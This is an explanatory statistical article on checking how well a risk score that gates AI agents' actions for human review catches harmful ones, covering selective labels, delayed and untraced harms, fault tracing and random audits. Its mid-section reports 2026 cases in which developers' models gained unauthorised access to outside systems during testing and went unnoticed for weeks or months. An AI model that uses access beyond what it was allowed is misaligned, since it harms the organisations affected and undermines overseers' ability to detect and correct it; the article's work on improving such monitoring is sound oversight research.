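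Missing at random and overlap are therefore separate requirements. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes both to derive exact answers, and uses a strict form of overlap in which the probability of observing an outcome must stay above some fixed positive number. When decision-makers see information that is missing from the data, it derives only ranges, and only for some error measures.

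In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that selective labels often violate overlap even when there are no unobservables. If a case is easy to decide, everyone decides it the same way. In New Hampshire, for instance, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges never release them, there is no data on what they would do if released, no matter how many cases the courts process.

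A model can make predictions for cases of this kind by extrapolating from others, but *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that this typically requires strong assumptions about the shape of the relationship between features and outcomes. In the earlier example with four score bands, 2% and 12% of actions in the two reviewed bands are harmful, matching the score's predictions. A curve through those points could continue down to 0.1% and 0.02% in the two lower bands, which are the score's predictions, or to 0.4% and 0.08%, which are the true rates. The review labels fit both curves equally well. Extrapolation is more plausible just below the threshold, where actions resemble reviewed ones, than for the 50,000 actions in the lowest band.

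De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the problem on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and only investigated referrals had a label, which recorded whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. De-Arteaga and colleagues also made a partly artificial version of the data, in which workers correctly dismissed every referral except those most likely to be investigated. A model trained on the investigated referrals then failed to recognise many dismissed ones as low-risk, and tests on investigated referrals didn't reveal the failure. In the real data the problem was much smaller, probably because workers dismissed few referrals with near certainty. A hard review threshold is closer to the artificial version, since every low-scored action goes unreviewed.

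Their remedy is to treat the experts' decision as the label wherever experts almost always agree, assuming they are then likely to be right. This is reasonable when many knowledgeable people reach the same conclusion independently, but it doesn't work for a review threshold. A fixed threshold always gives the same decision for the same score, so its consistency is no evidence that low-scored actions are harmless. To find out, an operator has to give those actions some chance of being checked.

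### Heart attacks that an ECG cannot reveal

Selective labels can also lead a model to rank cases backwards. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that detect acute coronary syndrome from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The syndrome is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. It includes heart attacks, some of which have a characteristic ECG, and unstable angina, which can occur with a normal one. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterization and choose patients for it partly on symptoms and blood tests that the models don't receive.

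Doctors have little reason to catheterize a patient with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, so the few who have the procedure are often ill. Patients with an abnormal ECG may have it even without other warning signs. As a result, among catheterized patients, disease can be more common in those with a normal ECG than in those with an abnormal one.

Schubert and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule. Take patients with the same ECG, x. Let a(x) be the chance of testing for those who have a form of the disease that the ECG cannot show, and b(x) the chance for those who don't. Then

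odds of hidden disease among tested patients = odds among all patients × a(x) ÷ b(x)

odds of hidden disease among untested patients = odds among all patients × (1 − a(x)) ÷ (1 − b(x)).

In their simulation, 70% of all disease was hidden from the ECG, and this hidden disease was equally common at every ECG reading. For the most normal ECG, the simulation's settings imply a = 0.815 and b = 0.135, so the odds of hidden disease are six times as high among tested patients as among all patients. For the most abnormal ECG, a and b are both 0.9, so the odds are the same in both groups. The total risks of disease, hidden or visible, are as follows.

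| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 35% | 56% |
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would assign the normal ECG a higher risk, although it carries the lower risk among untested patients. In the simulation, the model's AUROC for untested patients was 0.38. With the same testing policy, the AUROC fell below chance once hidden cases made up about 35–40% of all disease. Neither selective testing nor hidden disease caused the reversal alone.

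Schubert and colleagues then looked for the pattern in real patients. The first dataset, from a hospital emergency department, had 2,437 visits that led to catheterization within 10 days and 65,854 that led to neither catheterization nor a stress test. They trained three ECG models on the catheterized group to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery, and the models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 in that group. The untested patients had no such label, so Schubert and colleagues used major adverse cardiovascular events in the next 30 days instead. The AUROCs for these patients were 0.381 to 0.478, meaning patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events. Most of the events also happened in the untested group, which had 8,362 compared with 1,210 in the catheterized group.

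The second experiment used ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, where every patient in the dataset had an angiogram and a detailed diagnosis. Schubert and colleagues trained a separate model for each diagnosis and applied it unchanged to the emergency-department patients.

| Diagnosis the model learned to predict | AUROC for stent or bypass, catheterized patients | AUROC for adverse events, untested patients |
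|---|---|---|
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the characteristic ECG sign | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that sign | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

The model for any acute coronary syndrome was the best of the five on catheterized patients but close to chance on untested ones. Choosing a model by its results on catheterized patients would have favored it over three models that worked much better on untested patients. The unstable angina model ranked untested patients backwards, with events following 34.3% of visits in its lowest-scoring tenth and 5.7% in its highest.

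The real data fit the explanation but don't prove it. Adverse events are an imperfect stand-in for missed disease, as Schubert and colleagues acknowledge, and the two columns measure different outcomes. The unstable angina model also did worse than chance, at 0.402, when it predicted adverse events among catheterized patients, so the boundary between tested and untested patients can't account for all of its failure.

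An operator of AI agents could get the same reversal if people chose some of the actions to label using knowledge the scorer lacks. Suppose the scorer reads only a command's text, and engineers pick out ordinary-looking deletions for checking because they know which folders have no backup. The ordinary-looking commands that get labeled would then be unusually harmful, and a scorer retrained on those labels might rate ordinary commands as more dangerous than drastic ones.

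Schubert and colleagues compared corrections in their simulation. Weighting patients by their chance of being tested given the ECG alone left the AUROC at 0.378. Weighting by the true chance, which also depended on a clinical sign hidden from the model, raised it to 0.638. Training the model only on disease that the ECG can show also gave 0.638, but its predicted probabilities were less accurate.

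An operator could imitate the successful weighting by recording why staff chose each action for checking. The operator could also train the score only on harms that its inputs can reveal, or give the scorer more inputs, as Cursor does when its classifier opens a script before judging the command that runs it. The weighting worked, however, because every simulated patient had at least a 5% chance of being tested, whereas a hard threshold leaves low-scored actions with no chance of being checked.

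## Harms that surface late or are never traced to an action

An operator that never reviews low-scored actions can still learn about some of the harm they do, because customers complain, systems fail or money goes missing. But before such a harm can become a label, someone has to notice it and then link it to the action that caused it. A *surfaced harm* is one that somebody has noticed, whether or not they know its cause. A *traced harm* is a surfaced harm that somebody has linked to an action. The *observation window* is the time the operator allows for harm to surface before it counts an action as harmless. The number of harms on record is then

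recorded harms = true harms × probability of surfacing within the window × probability of tracing once surfaced.

In the running example, low-scored actions do harm 200 times. Suppose half of these harms surface within 90 days, and the operator traces one in five of those to an action. It then records 200 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 20 harms, as in the earlier example with incident tickets, so it again calculates a sensitivity of 400 ÷ 420, or 95%, when the true figure is 67%. It files the other 80 surfaced harms as losses of unknown cause, alongside losses due to staff, suppliers and faulty hardware.

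Because of this error, the calculated sensitivity rises as investigation gets worse. If the operator records a share q of the 200 harms, the calculated sensitivity is 400 ÷ (400 + 200q). An operator that cut its incident team and traced only 10 of the harms would calculate a sensitivity of 98%.

### Why recent actions look safe

If an operator counts a recent action as harmless because no harm has surfaced yet, that label mostly reflects the action's age. Suppose that half of the remaining harms surface in each period of 90 days, so that the share surfaced by age t, in days, is

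F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/90).

If the operator still traces one in five, its figures for the same 100,000 actions change as follows.

| Age of the actions | Harms surfaced | Harms traced | Calculated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21% | 8 | 98% |
| 90 days | 50% | 20 | 95% |
| 180 days | 75% | 30 | 93% |
| 360 days | 94% | 38 | 91% |

The bias can make a new score look like an improvement. If an operator replaced its score and, a month later, compared the new score's record with the old one's record from a year earlier, it would find 8 misses instead of 38, even if the two scores were equally good. Fast growth in an operator's use of agents has a similar effect, because most of the actions in its sample are then recent, however long it has been collecting data.

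This problem also arises in *just-in-time defect prediction*, in which a model scores each code change, when a developer submits it, for its chance of introducing a fault. The delay before the change can be labeled as faulty or clean is called *verification latency*. *IRJIT* (2022), which proposes a method for such prediction, cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that ignoring this latency can produce false estimates of a model's performance. A test that ignores it trains the model on labels that nobody would have had at the time.

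### How long discovery took in three cases from 2026

Three cases from 2026 give an idea of the delays when AI agents are involved. In each, a developer's model gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during training or testing.

| Developer | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
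| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |

OpenAI's case involved a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, and emailed the agency 29 days later, on 10 September. Agency staff saw the email the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will also examine why the government's own systems missed the breach.

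A second Australian incident took longer to find. OpenAI's agents accessed a New South Wales government website in June, but OpenAI didn't discover this until 29 September, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting. The gap was at least 91 days, so an operator with a 90-day window would have counted the action as harmless.

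Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected anything.

The Google incidents took place in tests run by Irregular, a security company. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular told the developers in late July and that Google confirmed the incidents after a press report in September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the four developers disclosed what Irregular regards as a single issue at different times. Dating these harms from public reports would therefore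 give different delays than dating them from the developers' own records.

These cases are evidence of slow discovery, but they don't show that a stakes score failed. Anthropic's models ran without the monitoring it applies to released products, and IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models ran without the full set of safeguards.

The cases also show that the delay before discovery may depend little on an action's age. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This gave Anthropic a reason to look for incidents, and it needed one day to find some that were up to three months old. OpenAI began its own review after the same incident. The chance of discovery therefore jumped in July for both old and recent actions, which a smooth curve like F(t) would not have predicted.

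### Waiting before labeling

The simplest remedy is to wait. *IRJIT* describes a procedure that labels a code change "defect-inducing" as soon as someone links a fault to it, and "clean" if a set waiting time passes without one. If a fault turns up after that, the label changes.

The waiting time is hard to choose. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes a study by Cabral, Minku and colleagues in which faults took from 1 day to more than 11 years to be found. The medians were typically close to 90 days or lower, and Cabral and colleagues considered a 90-day wait a good compromise. But where the median is 90 days, half of the faults that people eventually find are still labeled "clean" when the wait ends. The medians also leave out faults that nobody has found, so the real share of wrong labels is probably higher. The payments company Stripe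 waits only 60 days for disputes, and Meta uses a 60-day lookback.

Waiting longer gives better labels for older actions, but the agents change in the meantime. After a year, an operator would know a lot about how its score performed on a particular agent, but might no longer be using that agent. Statisticians call this *concept drift*, a change over time in the link between features and outcomes.

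Some harms take longer to appear than anyone can practically wait, such as those from a security flaw that no attacker has found yet. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) used hand-checked labels for source files from the Firefox browser and found that relying on bug reports leaves many vulnerable files labeled clean. The hidden flaws did not seem to be spread at random among the files. An operator that multiplied its recorded harms by the same correction factor for every kind of action could get the total roughly right and still misjudge which kinds are dangerous.

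### Survival curves

Survival analysis lets an operator use recent actions without treating their outcomes as final. Medical researchers use it to account for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. An action with no harm so far is *censored*, meaning the operator knows only that any harm will take longer to surface than the time that has already passed.

The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, divides the time since an action into intervals. For each interval, n is the number of actions under observation that still have no recorded harm, and d is the number whose harm the operator records during the interval. The estimated probability that an action reaches age t without a recorded harm is the product of (1 − d ÷ n) over all intervals up to t.

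Suppose half of the 90,000 low-scored actions ran 180 days ago and half ran 90 days ago, with 100 harmful actions in each half. The delays and the tracing rate are the same as before.

- In the first 90 days after each action, the operator records 20 harms among 90,000 actions.
- In the next 90 days it can observe only the older half, and records 5 harms among 44,990 actions.

The raw count is 25 recorded harms. The estimated probability of a recorded harm within 180 days is about 20 ÷ 90,000 + 5 ÷ 44,990, or 0.033%, which comes to 30 harms among 90,000 actions. This matches the 30 that the operator would have recorded if all the actions had been 180 days old.

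The curve stops at 180 days because the operator has no older actions to learn from. It also relies on harm from the newer half surfacing at the same pace as harm from the older half. The two paces would differ after a sudden review of old logs, like those in July 2026, or after a change in the agent that made its mistakes harder to spot.

### The delayed-feedback model from advertising

To estimate how much harm will take longer to surface than the age of the oldest actions in the data, the operator has to assume how the delays are distributed. Advertisers have a similar problem when they estimate how often an ad leads to a purchase. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) notes that the purchase may come up to a month after someone sees the ad. If a company waits a month for complete data, its predictions are out of date, but if it doesn't wait, it counts future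 buyers as people who will never buy.

Chapelle's model jointly estimates the probability that a purchase will ever follow and the distribution of the delay if it does. *Display advertising* (2017) describes this as a mixture model, because the people who haven't bought anything are a mixture of those who never will and those who will later.

Applied to agents, let p be the probability that an action ever leads to a recorded harm, and let the delay follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. This is the pattern in F(t) above, where a median of 90 days gives λ = ln 2 ÷ 90. The probability of what the operator has observed is then:

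- p × λe^(−λd) for an action whose harm surfaced after d days (strictly, a probability density);
- (1 − p) + p × e^(−λa) for an action of age a with no recorded harm, since it is either harmless or has a harm still to surface.

Fitting the model means finding the values of p and λ that make the whole set of observations most probable. In Chapelle's version, p and λ can both vary with the features of the case, so some kinds of action could have longer delays than others.

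The model also gives the probability that an action with no harm so far will still turn out badly:

p × e^(−λa) ÷ (1 − p + p × e^(−λa)).

If an action has a 2% chance of causing harm, and the delay before harm surfaces is exponentially distributed with a median of 90 days, then the probability that the action is harmful when no harm has surfaced is 1.0% after 90 days and 0.13% after 360 days. Simple labeling would count the action as certainly harmless in both cases.

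The exponential curve is convenient but often wrong for software. With a median delay of 90 days, it puts the chance of an 11-year delay at less than one in a trillion, yet Cabral and colleagues found at least one. Later models allow more flexible curves, but no curve can be estimated from the data beyond the longest delay they cover.

### What a delay correction leaves out

In the original example, all the low-scored actions are 90 days old and the operator has recorded 20 harms. A delay model that correctly estimates that half of all harms surface within 90 days would double that count to 40, but the true number is 200.

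| Correction | Estimated harmful low-scored actions | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 95% |
| Delay only | 40 | 91% |
| Tracing only | 100 | 80% |
| Delay and tracing | 200 | 67% |

The delay model falls short because it learns only from traced harms. If h is the probability that an action is harmful and τ is the probability that the operator traces a harm once it surfaces, then

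P(recorded harm by age t) = h × τ × F(t).

An operator can learn F(t) and the product h × τ by watching its records over time, but it can't separate h from τ. It would eventually record 40 harms if 200 occurred and it traced 20% of them, or if 50 occurred and it traced 80%. The records would look the same in both cases, so a larger sample or a longer wait wouldn't help.

*Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) distinguishes labels that arrive immediately, after a finite delay, or never, and calls the last case extreme latency. The label for an untraced harm never arrives, and a delay model cannot detect that it is missing. Advertisers have less trouble with this because their software can often match a purchase to an earlier click.

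The problem gets worse if late harms are harder to trace, for instance because the operator deletes old logs. Suppose 100 harms surface in the first 90 days and another 100 surface later, and the operator traces 20% of the early ones but only 5% of the late ones. It will then trace 20 early harms and 5 late ones. A delay model fitted to those 25 harms would estimate that 80% of harms surface within 90 days, and would correct the 90-day count from 20 to 25.

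### Tracing faults in software

Software engineers have a well-studied method for tracing, the SZZ algorithm, named after the initials of its three inventors. It relies on version control, which stores a project's history as a series of *commits*, or saved sets of changes. As *AgentSZZ* (2026) explains, the algorithm works backwards from a repair:

1. Take a commit that fixed a bug.
2. List the lines of code that the fix deleted or modified.
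3. Find the earlier commit that last touched each of those lines.
4. Treat those earlier commits as candidates for having introduced the bug.

Suppose an agent changes the line that calculates a discount, and two months later an engineer corrects the same line after customers complain. SZZ would link the correction to the agent's commit. The agent's change would then get a label, even if nobody had reviewed it.

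*SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) reports that datasets for defect prediction are built on labels from SZZ, so its mistakes affect any model trained on them. SZZ can flag a harmless commit, because the last commit to touch a line may only have added a comment or changed the spacing. It can also miss the commit that caused the problem. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) cites a finding by Wen and colleagues that SZZ often fails when the fix and the original mistake don't touch the same lines. For example, if an agent forgets to add a security check, the fix may consist entirely of new lines, which have no earlier commit for SZZ to trace.

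Later variants discard unlikely candidates. One ignores comments and blank lines, another ignores merges between branches, and a third detects changes that only reorganise code. R-SZZ keeps only the most recent candidate. *LLM4SZZ* (2025) compared several older methods with its own, which uses a language model to assess the candidates. Of the older methods, the basic algorithm found the largest share of the commits that introduced bugs, while R-SZZ had the highest precision, meaning the share of commits it identified that had introduced a bug. The language model method improved precision by 2.4% to 9.2% over the existing methods, but it found fewer of the bug-introducing commits than the basic algorithm.

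Error rates of this kind depend on an answer key, which may be wrong. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026) tested Claude Code and four other tools based on language models against a standard set of answers derived from developers' own statements. It found label errors in seven cases, corrected four, and dropped the other three because the public history was insufficient or because several changes had played different causal roles. Higo and colleagues avoid uncertain answers by generating artificial project histories in which they know which commit introduced the bug. They offer 279 scenarios and compare each tool with 26 naive rules, such as always naming the second commit, to see whether a simple rule could do as well. The artificial histories are less realistic than the real projects that most evaluations use.

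Missed links raise the calculated sensitivity because they leave out harmful actions that the score rated low. Wrong links usually lower it, because about 90% of the actions that ran had low scores, so most wrongly blamed actions count as misses. Suppose that, besides the 20 correct links, the operator wrongly blames 20 harmless actions, 18 of them low-scored and 2 high-scored. The calculated sensitivity becomes 402 ÷ 440, or 91%. This is closer to the true 67% than the 95% calculated without the wrong links, but only because the two errors partly offset each other.

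SZZ also needs a fix to start from and a line-by-line history to search, and emails and payments have neither. An operator could create something similar by tagging every file, record or payment an agent changes with the action's identifier, so that anyone who finds a problem can look up which action last changed it.

In the 2026 cases, the search instead started from the models' actions and worked towards the harm. Anthropic searched records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. This works even when the victim hasn't noticed anything, but it can be expensive. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data and has notified more than 100 organisations, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Bot Mutiny puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day.

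### Harms with many causes or many small victims

The formula for recorded harms assumes that each harm has one cause. Sometimes several actions contribute, which is one of the reasons *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* gives for dropping cases. Suppose the agent that makes up an inventory figure is followed by a second agent that orders goods based on it and a third that pays the supplier. The operator could label only the made-up figure as harmful, only the payment, or all three actions. If the payment scored high and the other two actions scored low, the loss counts as a miss, a success for the score, or two misses and one success, respectively.

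A common test is to count an action as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. All three actions count, since the company would have kept its money if any one of them had not occurred. But the test can also count no action as a cause. If ten agents send requests that together crash a server, and any nine would have been enough, the crash would have happened without any particular one of them. Each request's low score may have been correct, and labels on individual actions can't capture the danger of the combination.

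The number of harms depends on whether one counts incidents or test runs. Anthropic's three incidents involved six test runs, because four runs affected the same organisation. Along with the models' actions, a misconfiguration helped cause the incidents by leaving the test machines connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it.

An operator should therefore choose a rule for shared harms before looking at the scores. It could divide each harm into fractions that add up to one, so that long chains don't dominate the total. The fractions will be partly arbitrary, but the operator can recalculate sensitivity under several rules to see how much it changes.

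Other harms have a clear cause but are too small for anyone to report. If an agent sends a confusing email to 10,000 customers and each loses one minute, the total is about 167 hours, yet perhaps nobody complains. Such harms are very unlikely to surface, however long the operator waits. The operator might detect them in aggregate by comparing refunds or customer service calls before and after deploying the agent, or between offices with and without it. A difference would suggest that some of the agent's actions do harm, but it wouldn't identify which ones, so it couldn't provide the labels needed to check a score.

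### When investigators follow the score

Tracing a harm to an action takes effort, so after an incident an investigator might reasonably start with the actions that the system scored as dangerous. The operator may also keep detailed logs for those actions and only brief ones for the rest. The chance of tracing a harm then depends on the same score that the harm labels are meant to test.

Suppose the reviewers in the example approve 20 harmful high-scored actions, and that all harms eventually surface. If investigators trace 80% of the harms from high-scored actions and 20% of the 200 from low-scored ones, they will trace 16 from the first group and 40 from the second. Low-scored actions will then appear to cause 71% of the harm that gets past the system, when they really cause 91%. The same records would make a new score look less accurate than it is. If it flags harmful actions that the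 old score rated low, most of those warnings will look like false alarms because nobody traced the harms.

Investigators tend to work harder on large losses, so the harms they trace are larger on average than the ones they don't. An operator that uses traced harms to check its estimates of how much harm an action would do if it were wrong will therefore set those estimates too high.

The operator can reduce some of these problems by logging all actions in equal detail, keeping logs for longer than the observation window, and hiding the scores from investigators until they have named a cause. It can also estimate the tracing rate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of untraced losses. Suppose it samples 20 of the 80 untraced losses in the original example and traces 19 to harmful low-scored actions. It can then estimate that 76 of the 80 have the same kind of cause. Adding the 20 it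 had already traced gives 96 surfaced harms, close to the true 100, and correcting for delay raises the estimate to 192. Losses whose evidence has disappeared will still go untraced, and a sample of surfaced losses excludes harms that nobody noticed.

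## Random audits of low-scored actions

In a *random audit*, the operator selects some low-scored actions at random, with known probabilities, and has someone examine each one whether or not anyone has reported a loss. Apart from chance differences, the sampled actions are then typical of the unsampled ones. Every low-scored action also has some chance of getting a label, which restores the overlap that a hard review threshold removes.

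### How to run an audit

An operator could audit its low-scored actions in five steps:

1. Write down what counts as harm, including borderline cases, before anyone examines an action.
2. Each time a low-scored action runs, let a random number decide whether it joins the audit, and record the probability. For each action drawn, save full logs and a copy of whatever the action changed.
3. Wait until the observation window has passed.
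4. Give an auditor the action, its logs and access to the systems it touched, but not its score.
5. Scale up the number of harmful actions found, using the recorded probabilities.

Sampling actions as they run, rather than months later, lets the auditor examine the evidence while it still exists. The sampled actions should go ahead as usual, because stopping them would leave their outcomes unknown. The audit doesn't cover the 400 actions that reviewers blocked in the running example, because their outcomes are unknown too. Releasing some of those at random would be a separate experiment.

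Auditors shouldn't see the score, because someone who knows that an action scored low may expect to find nothing and stop looking early. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) provides some evidence that information shown to a checker can affect the verdicts. It audited a language model's labels for whether job postings offered remote work. When the person checking the postings could see the salaries, the verdicts varied with salary about three times as steeply as when the salaries were hidden. The comparison used only 200 postings, and Farahat calls the difference suggestive.

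Hiding the scores from auditors does little if they know that every action in the sample scored low. An operator can therefore mix in some high-scored actions that reviewers approved. Auditing these also measures how much harm the reviewers missed, which is assumed to be zero in the running example.

### From audited actions to sensitivity

The scaling-up uses inverse-probability weighting. Let πᵢ be the probability that action i gets a label, Yᵢ be 1 if the action is harmful and 0 if not, and Tᵢ be 1 if it scored above the threshold and 0 if not. Adding over all labeled actions,

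estimated harmful actions = Σ Yᵢ ÷ πᵢ

estimated sensitivity = Σ (Tᵢ × Yᵢ ÷ πᵢ) ÷ Σ (Yᵢ ÷ πᵢ).

Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, credit this estimator of sensitivity to Alonzo and Pepe, who built on work by Horvitz and Thompson.

Suppose the operator audits 1,500 of its 90,000 low-scored actions, chosen with equal probability. Each low-scored action has a 1 in 60 chance of being audited (π = 1/60), so each harmful one that the auditors find counts as 60. The other 10,000 actions are all reviewed (π = 1), so each harmful one counts once. The true number of harmful low-scored actions is 200, so the auditors should find about three. If they find exactly three, the estimate is 3 × 60 = 180 harmful low-scored actions. With the 400 harmful actions found in review, the estimated sensitivity is 400 ÷ 580, or 69%, compared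 with a true sensitivity of 400 ÷ 600, or 67%.

The correction that Begg and Greenes devised for medical tests reaches the same answer from proportions. Using Bayes' rule, it calculates

sensitivity = P(high) × P(harmful | high, labeled) ÷ [P(high) × P(harmful | high, labeled) + P(low) × P(harmful | low, labeled)].

In the example, 10% of actions score high, and 4% of those are harmful. The other 90% score low, and 3 in 1,500 of those audited are harmful. The estimated share of harmful actions that score high is therefore 0.004 ÷ (0.004 + 0.0018), again 69%. The two methods agree whenever an action's chance of being labeled depends only on whether it scores above or below the threshold. Weighting is more convenient when the operator audits some kinds of low-scored action more often than others.

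Both methods assume that the unchecked low-scored actions are harmful as often as the checked ones. Random selection makes this true on average. Without it, the assumption can rest on a single case, as in a prostate screening study described in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022). Of the 403 men with complete results, 221 tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one of the 221 had a biopsy, because software had spotted a lesion on his scan. The Begg and Greenes formula assigns his result to the other 220, so either all 221 count as having cancer or none do. Day and colleagues pass on a recommendation that a random share of people with negative results should have the definitive test.

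The size of the weights also matters. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* works through a case in which doctors had verified the disease status of 109 of 111 patients with a particular pair of test results. Eight of the verified patients had the disease, so they count as 8 × 111 ÷ 109, or 8.1. An error about one of them would change the total by only about 1, compared with 60 for an error about one audited action in the running example.

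### What three harms or none can establish

The auditors found three harmful actions in 1,500 audits, but by chance they could easily have found one or six. The 95% interval for the total number of harmful low-scored actions runs from about 37 to 526. The auditors would have had about a 2.5% chance of finding three or more if the total were 37, and about the same chance of finding three or fewer if it were 526. This range puts the sensitivity between about 43% and 92%.

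Though wide, this interval is useful. It excludes both 20 and 2,000 harmful low-scored actions, neither of which the review records could rule out.

If the auditors find no harm, both formulas give a sensitivity of 100%, which is far higher than the audits can justify. When a share p of low-scored actions is harmful, the chance that n audits all find no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. The *rule of three* therefore says that after n clean audits, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. For 1,500 clean audits the limit is 0.2%, or 180 of the 90,000 actions, so the operator could claim only that sensitivity is at least 69%. To claim at least 95%, it would need about 12,000 clean audits.

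The next table shows what larger and smaller audits would typically achieve in the example.

| Audits | Harms found | 95% interval for harmful low-scored actions | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1 | 5 to 1,114 | 26% to 99% |
| 1,500 | 3 | 37 to 526 | 43% to 92% |
| 4,500 | 10 | 96 to 368 | 52% to 81% |
| 13,500 | 30 | 135 to 286 | 58% to 75% |

The margin of error depends mainly on how many harms the auditors find, so halving it takes about four times as many audits. The number of actions the agents perform matters little. With 1,500 audits and the same rate of harm, an operator with 900,000 low-scored actions would estimate its sensitivity about as precisely as an operator with 90,000. Farahat makes a similar point about labels from language models. Past a certain point, only a larger audit or a better label makes the corrected results more precise, even though labeling more records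 is cheap.

Audits can take a lot of expert time. The specialists who judged the cardiac arrest deaths spent a combined 43 minutes or so on each case. At that rate, 1,500 audits would take nearly 1,100 hours, and 13,500 nearly 10,000 hours. Many agent actions are much simpler to check, but a change to a database record may not be, because reviewers would have to trace its effects through other systems.

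### The effect of one more false negative

Medical researchers often apply these corrections to very few false negatives. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show the danger with an invented screening study of 500 patients. An imaging test gives 100 of them an abnormal result, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal result, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

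Among the biopsied patients alone, the test's sensitivity is 50 ÷ 55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35 ÷ 60, or 58%. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same test result. Two thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal results gives 67 cancers, and one eighth of the 400 with normal results gives 50. The corrected sensitivity is 67 ÷ 117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%, so the test is worse at finding cancer and better at clearing healthy people than the biopsied patients alone suggested.

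Cronin and Vickers then vary the number of cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal results. The corrected sensitivity is 57% with five cancers, 63% with four, 69% with three, 77% with two, 87% with one and 100% with none, so a single patient can change the result by 10 percentage points or more. The audit of 1,500 agent actions would give the same percentages because the ratios are almost equal. Each harm found in the audit counts as 60, compared with 400 found by review, and each cancer among the 40 patients counts as 10, compared with 67.

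The problem also occurs in published research. One study of a test for human papillomavirus reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for cervical cancer. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, and there were no false negatives. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one false negative would have cut the figure to 70%. By contrast, the corrected sensitivity of 65% for the SPECT heart scan was based on 32 false negatives. It would have been 68% with 25 and 62% with 40.

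Cronin and Vickers examined the overall ranking measure, AUROC, by simulating 5,000 people, 10% of them with the disease, and a test with a true AUROC of 0.750. They then hid the disease status of about 90% of the people, keeping it mostly for those with high test results, and applied the correction. Five repetitions on the same 5,000 people gave corrected AUROCs of 0.690, 0.852, 0.550, 0.812 and 0.790, which would suggest anything from a nearly useless test to a good one. Each repetition found between zero and four false negatives among people with below-average results, compared with 99 in the full data.

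They also ran 2,000 simulations for each of several verification plans. "Coverage" in the table is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value, so it should be 95%.

| Share verified | Who was verified | Middle 95% of AUROCs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everyone | 0.728 to 0.774 | 95% |
| 60% | Mostly people with high results | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 10% | Mostly people with high results | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
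| 10% | People across the whole range of results | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost nobody in the lowest three tenths | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

The last two rows, which matter most for an operator, show that verifying about 500 people across the whole range of test results was more reliable than verifying about 3,000 but very few of those with the lowest results. An operator that keeps expanding review just above and below its threshold could therefore add thousands of labels and still not know the threshold's sensitivity.

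The intervals were too narrow because they came from bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. If the data contain no false negatives, no resample will either. The correction can also underestimate sensitivity. In simulations by Arifin and Yusof with 200 patients, 10% of them ill, and a true sensitivity of 90%, both weighting and the Begg and Greenes method gave estimates that were 6.3 percentage points too low on average. With 1,000 patients, the error was very small.

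### Auditing more heavily near the threshold

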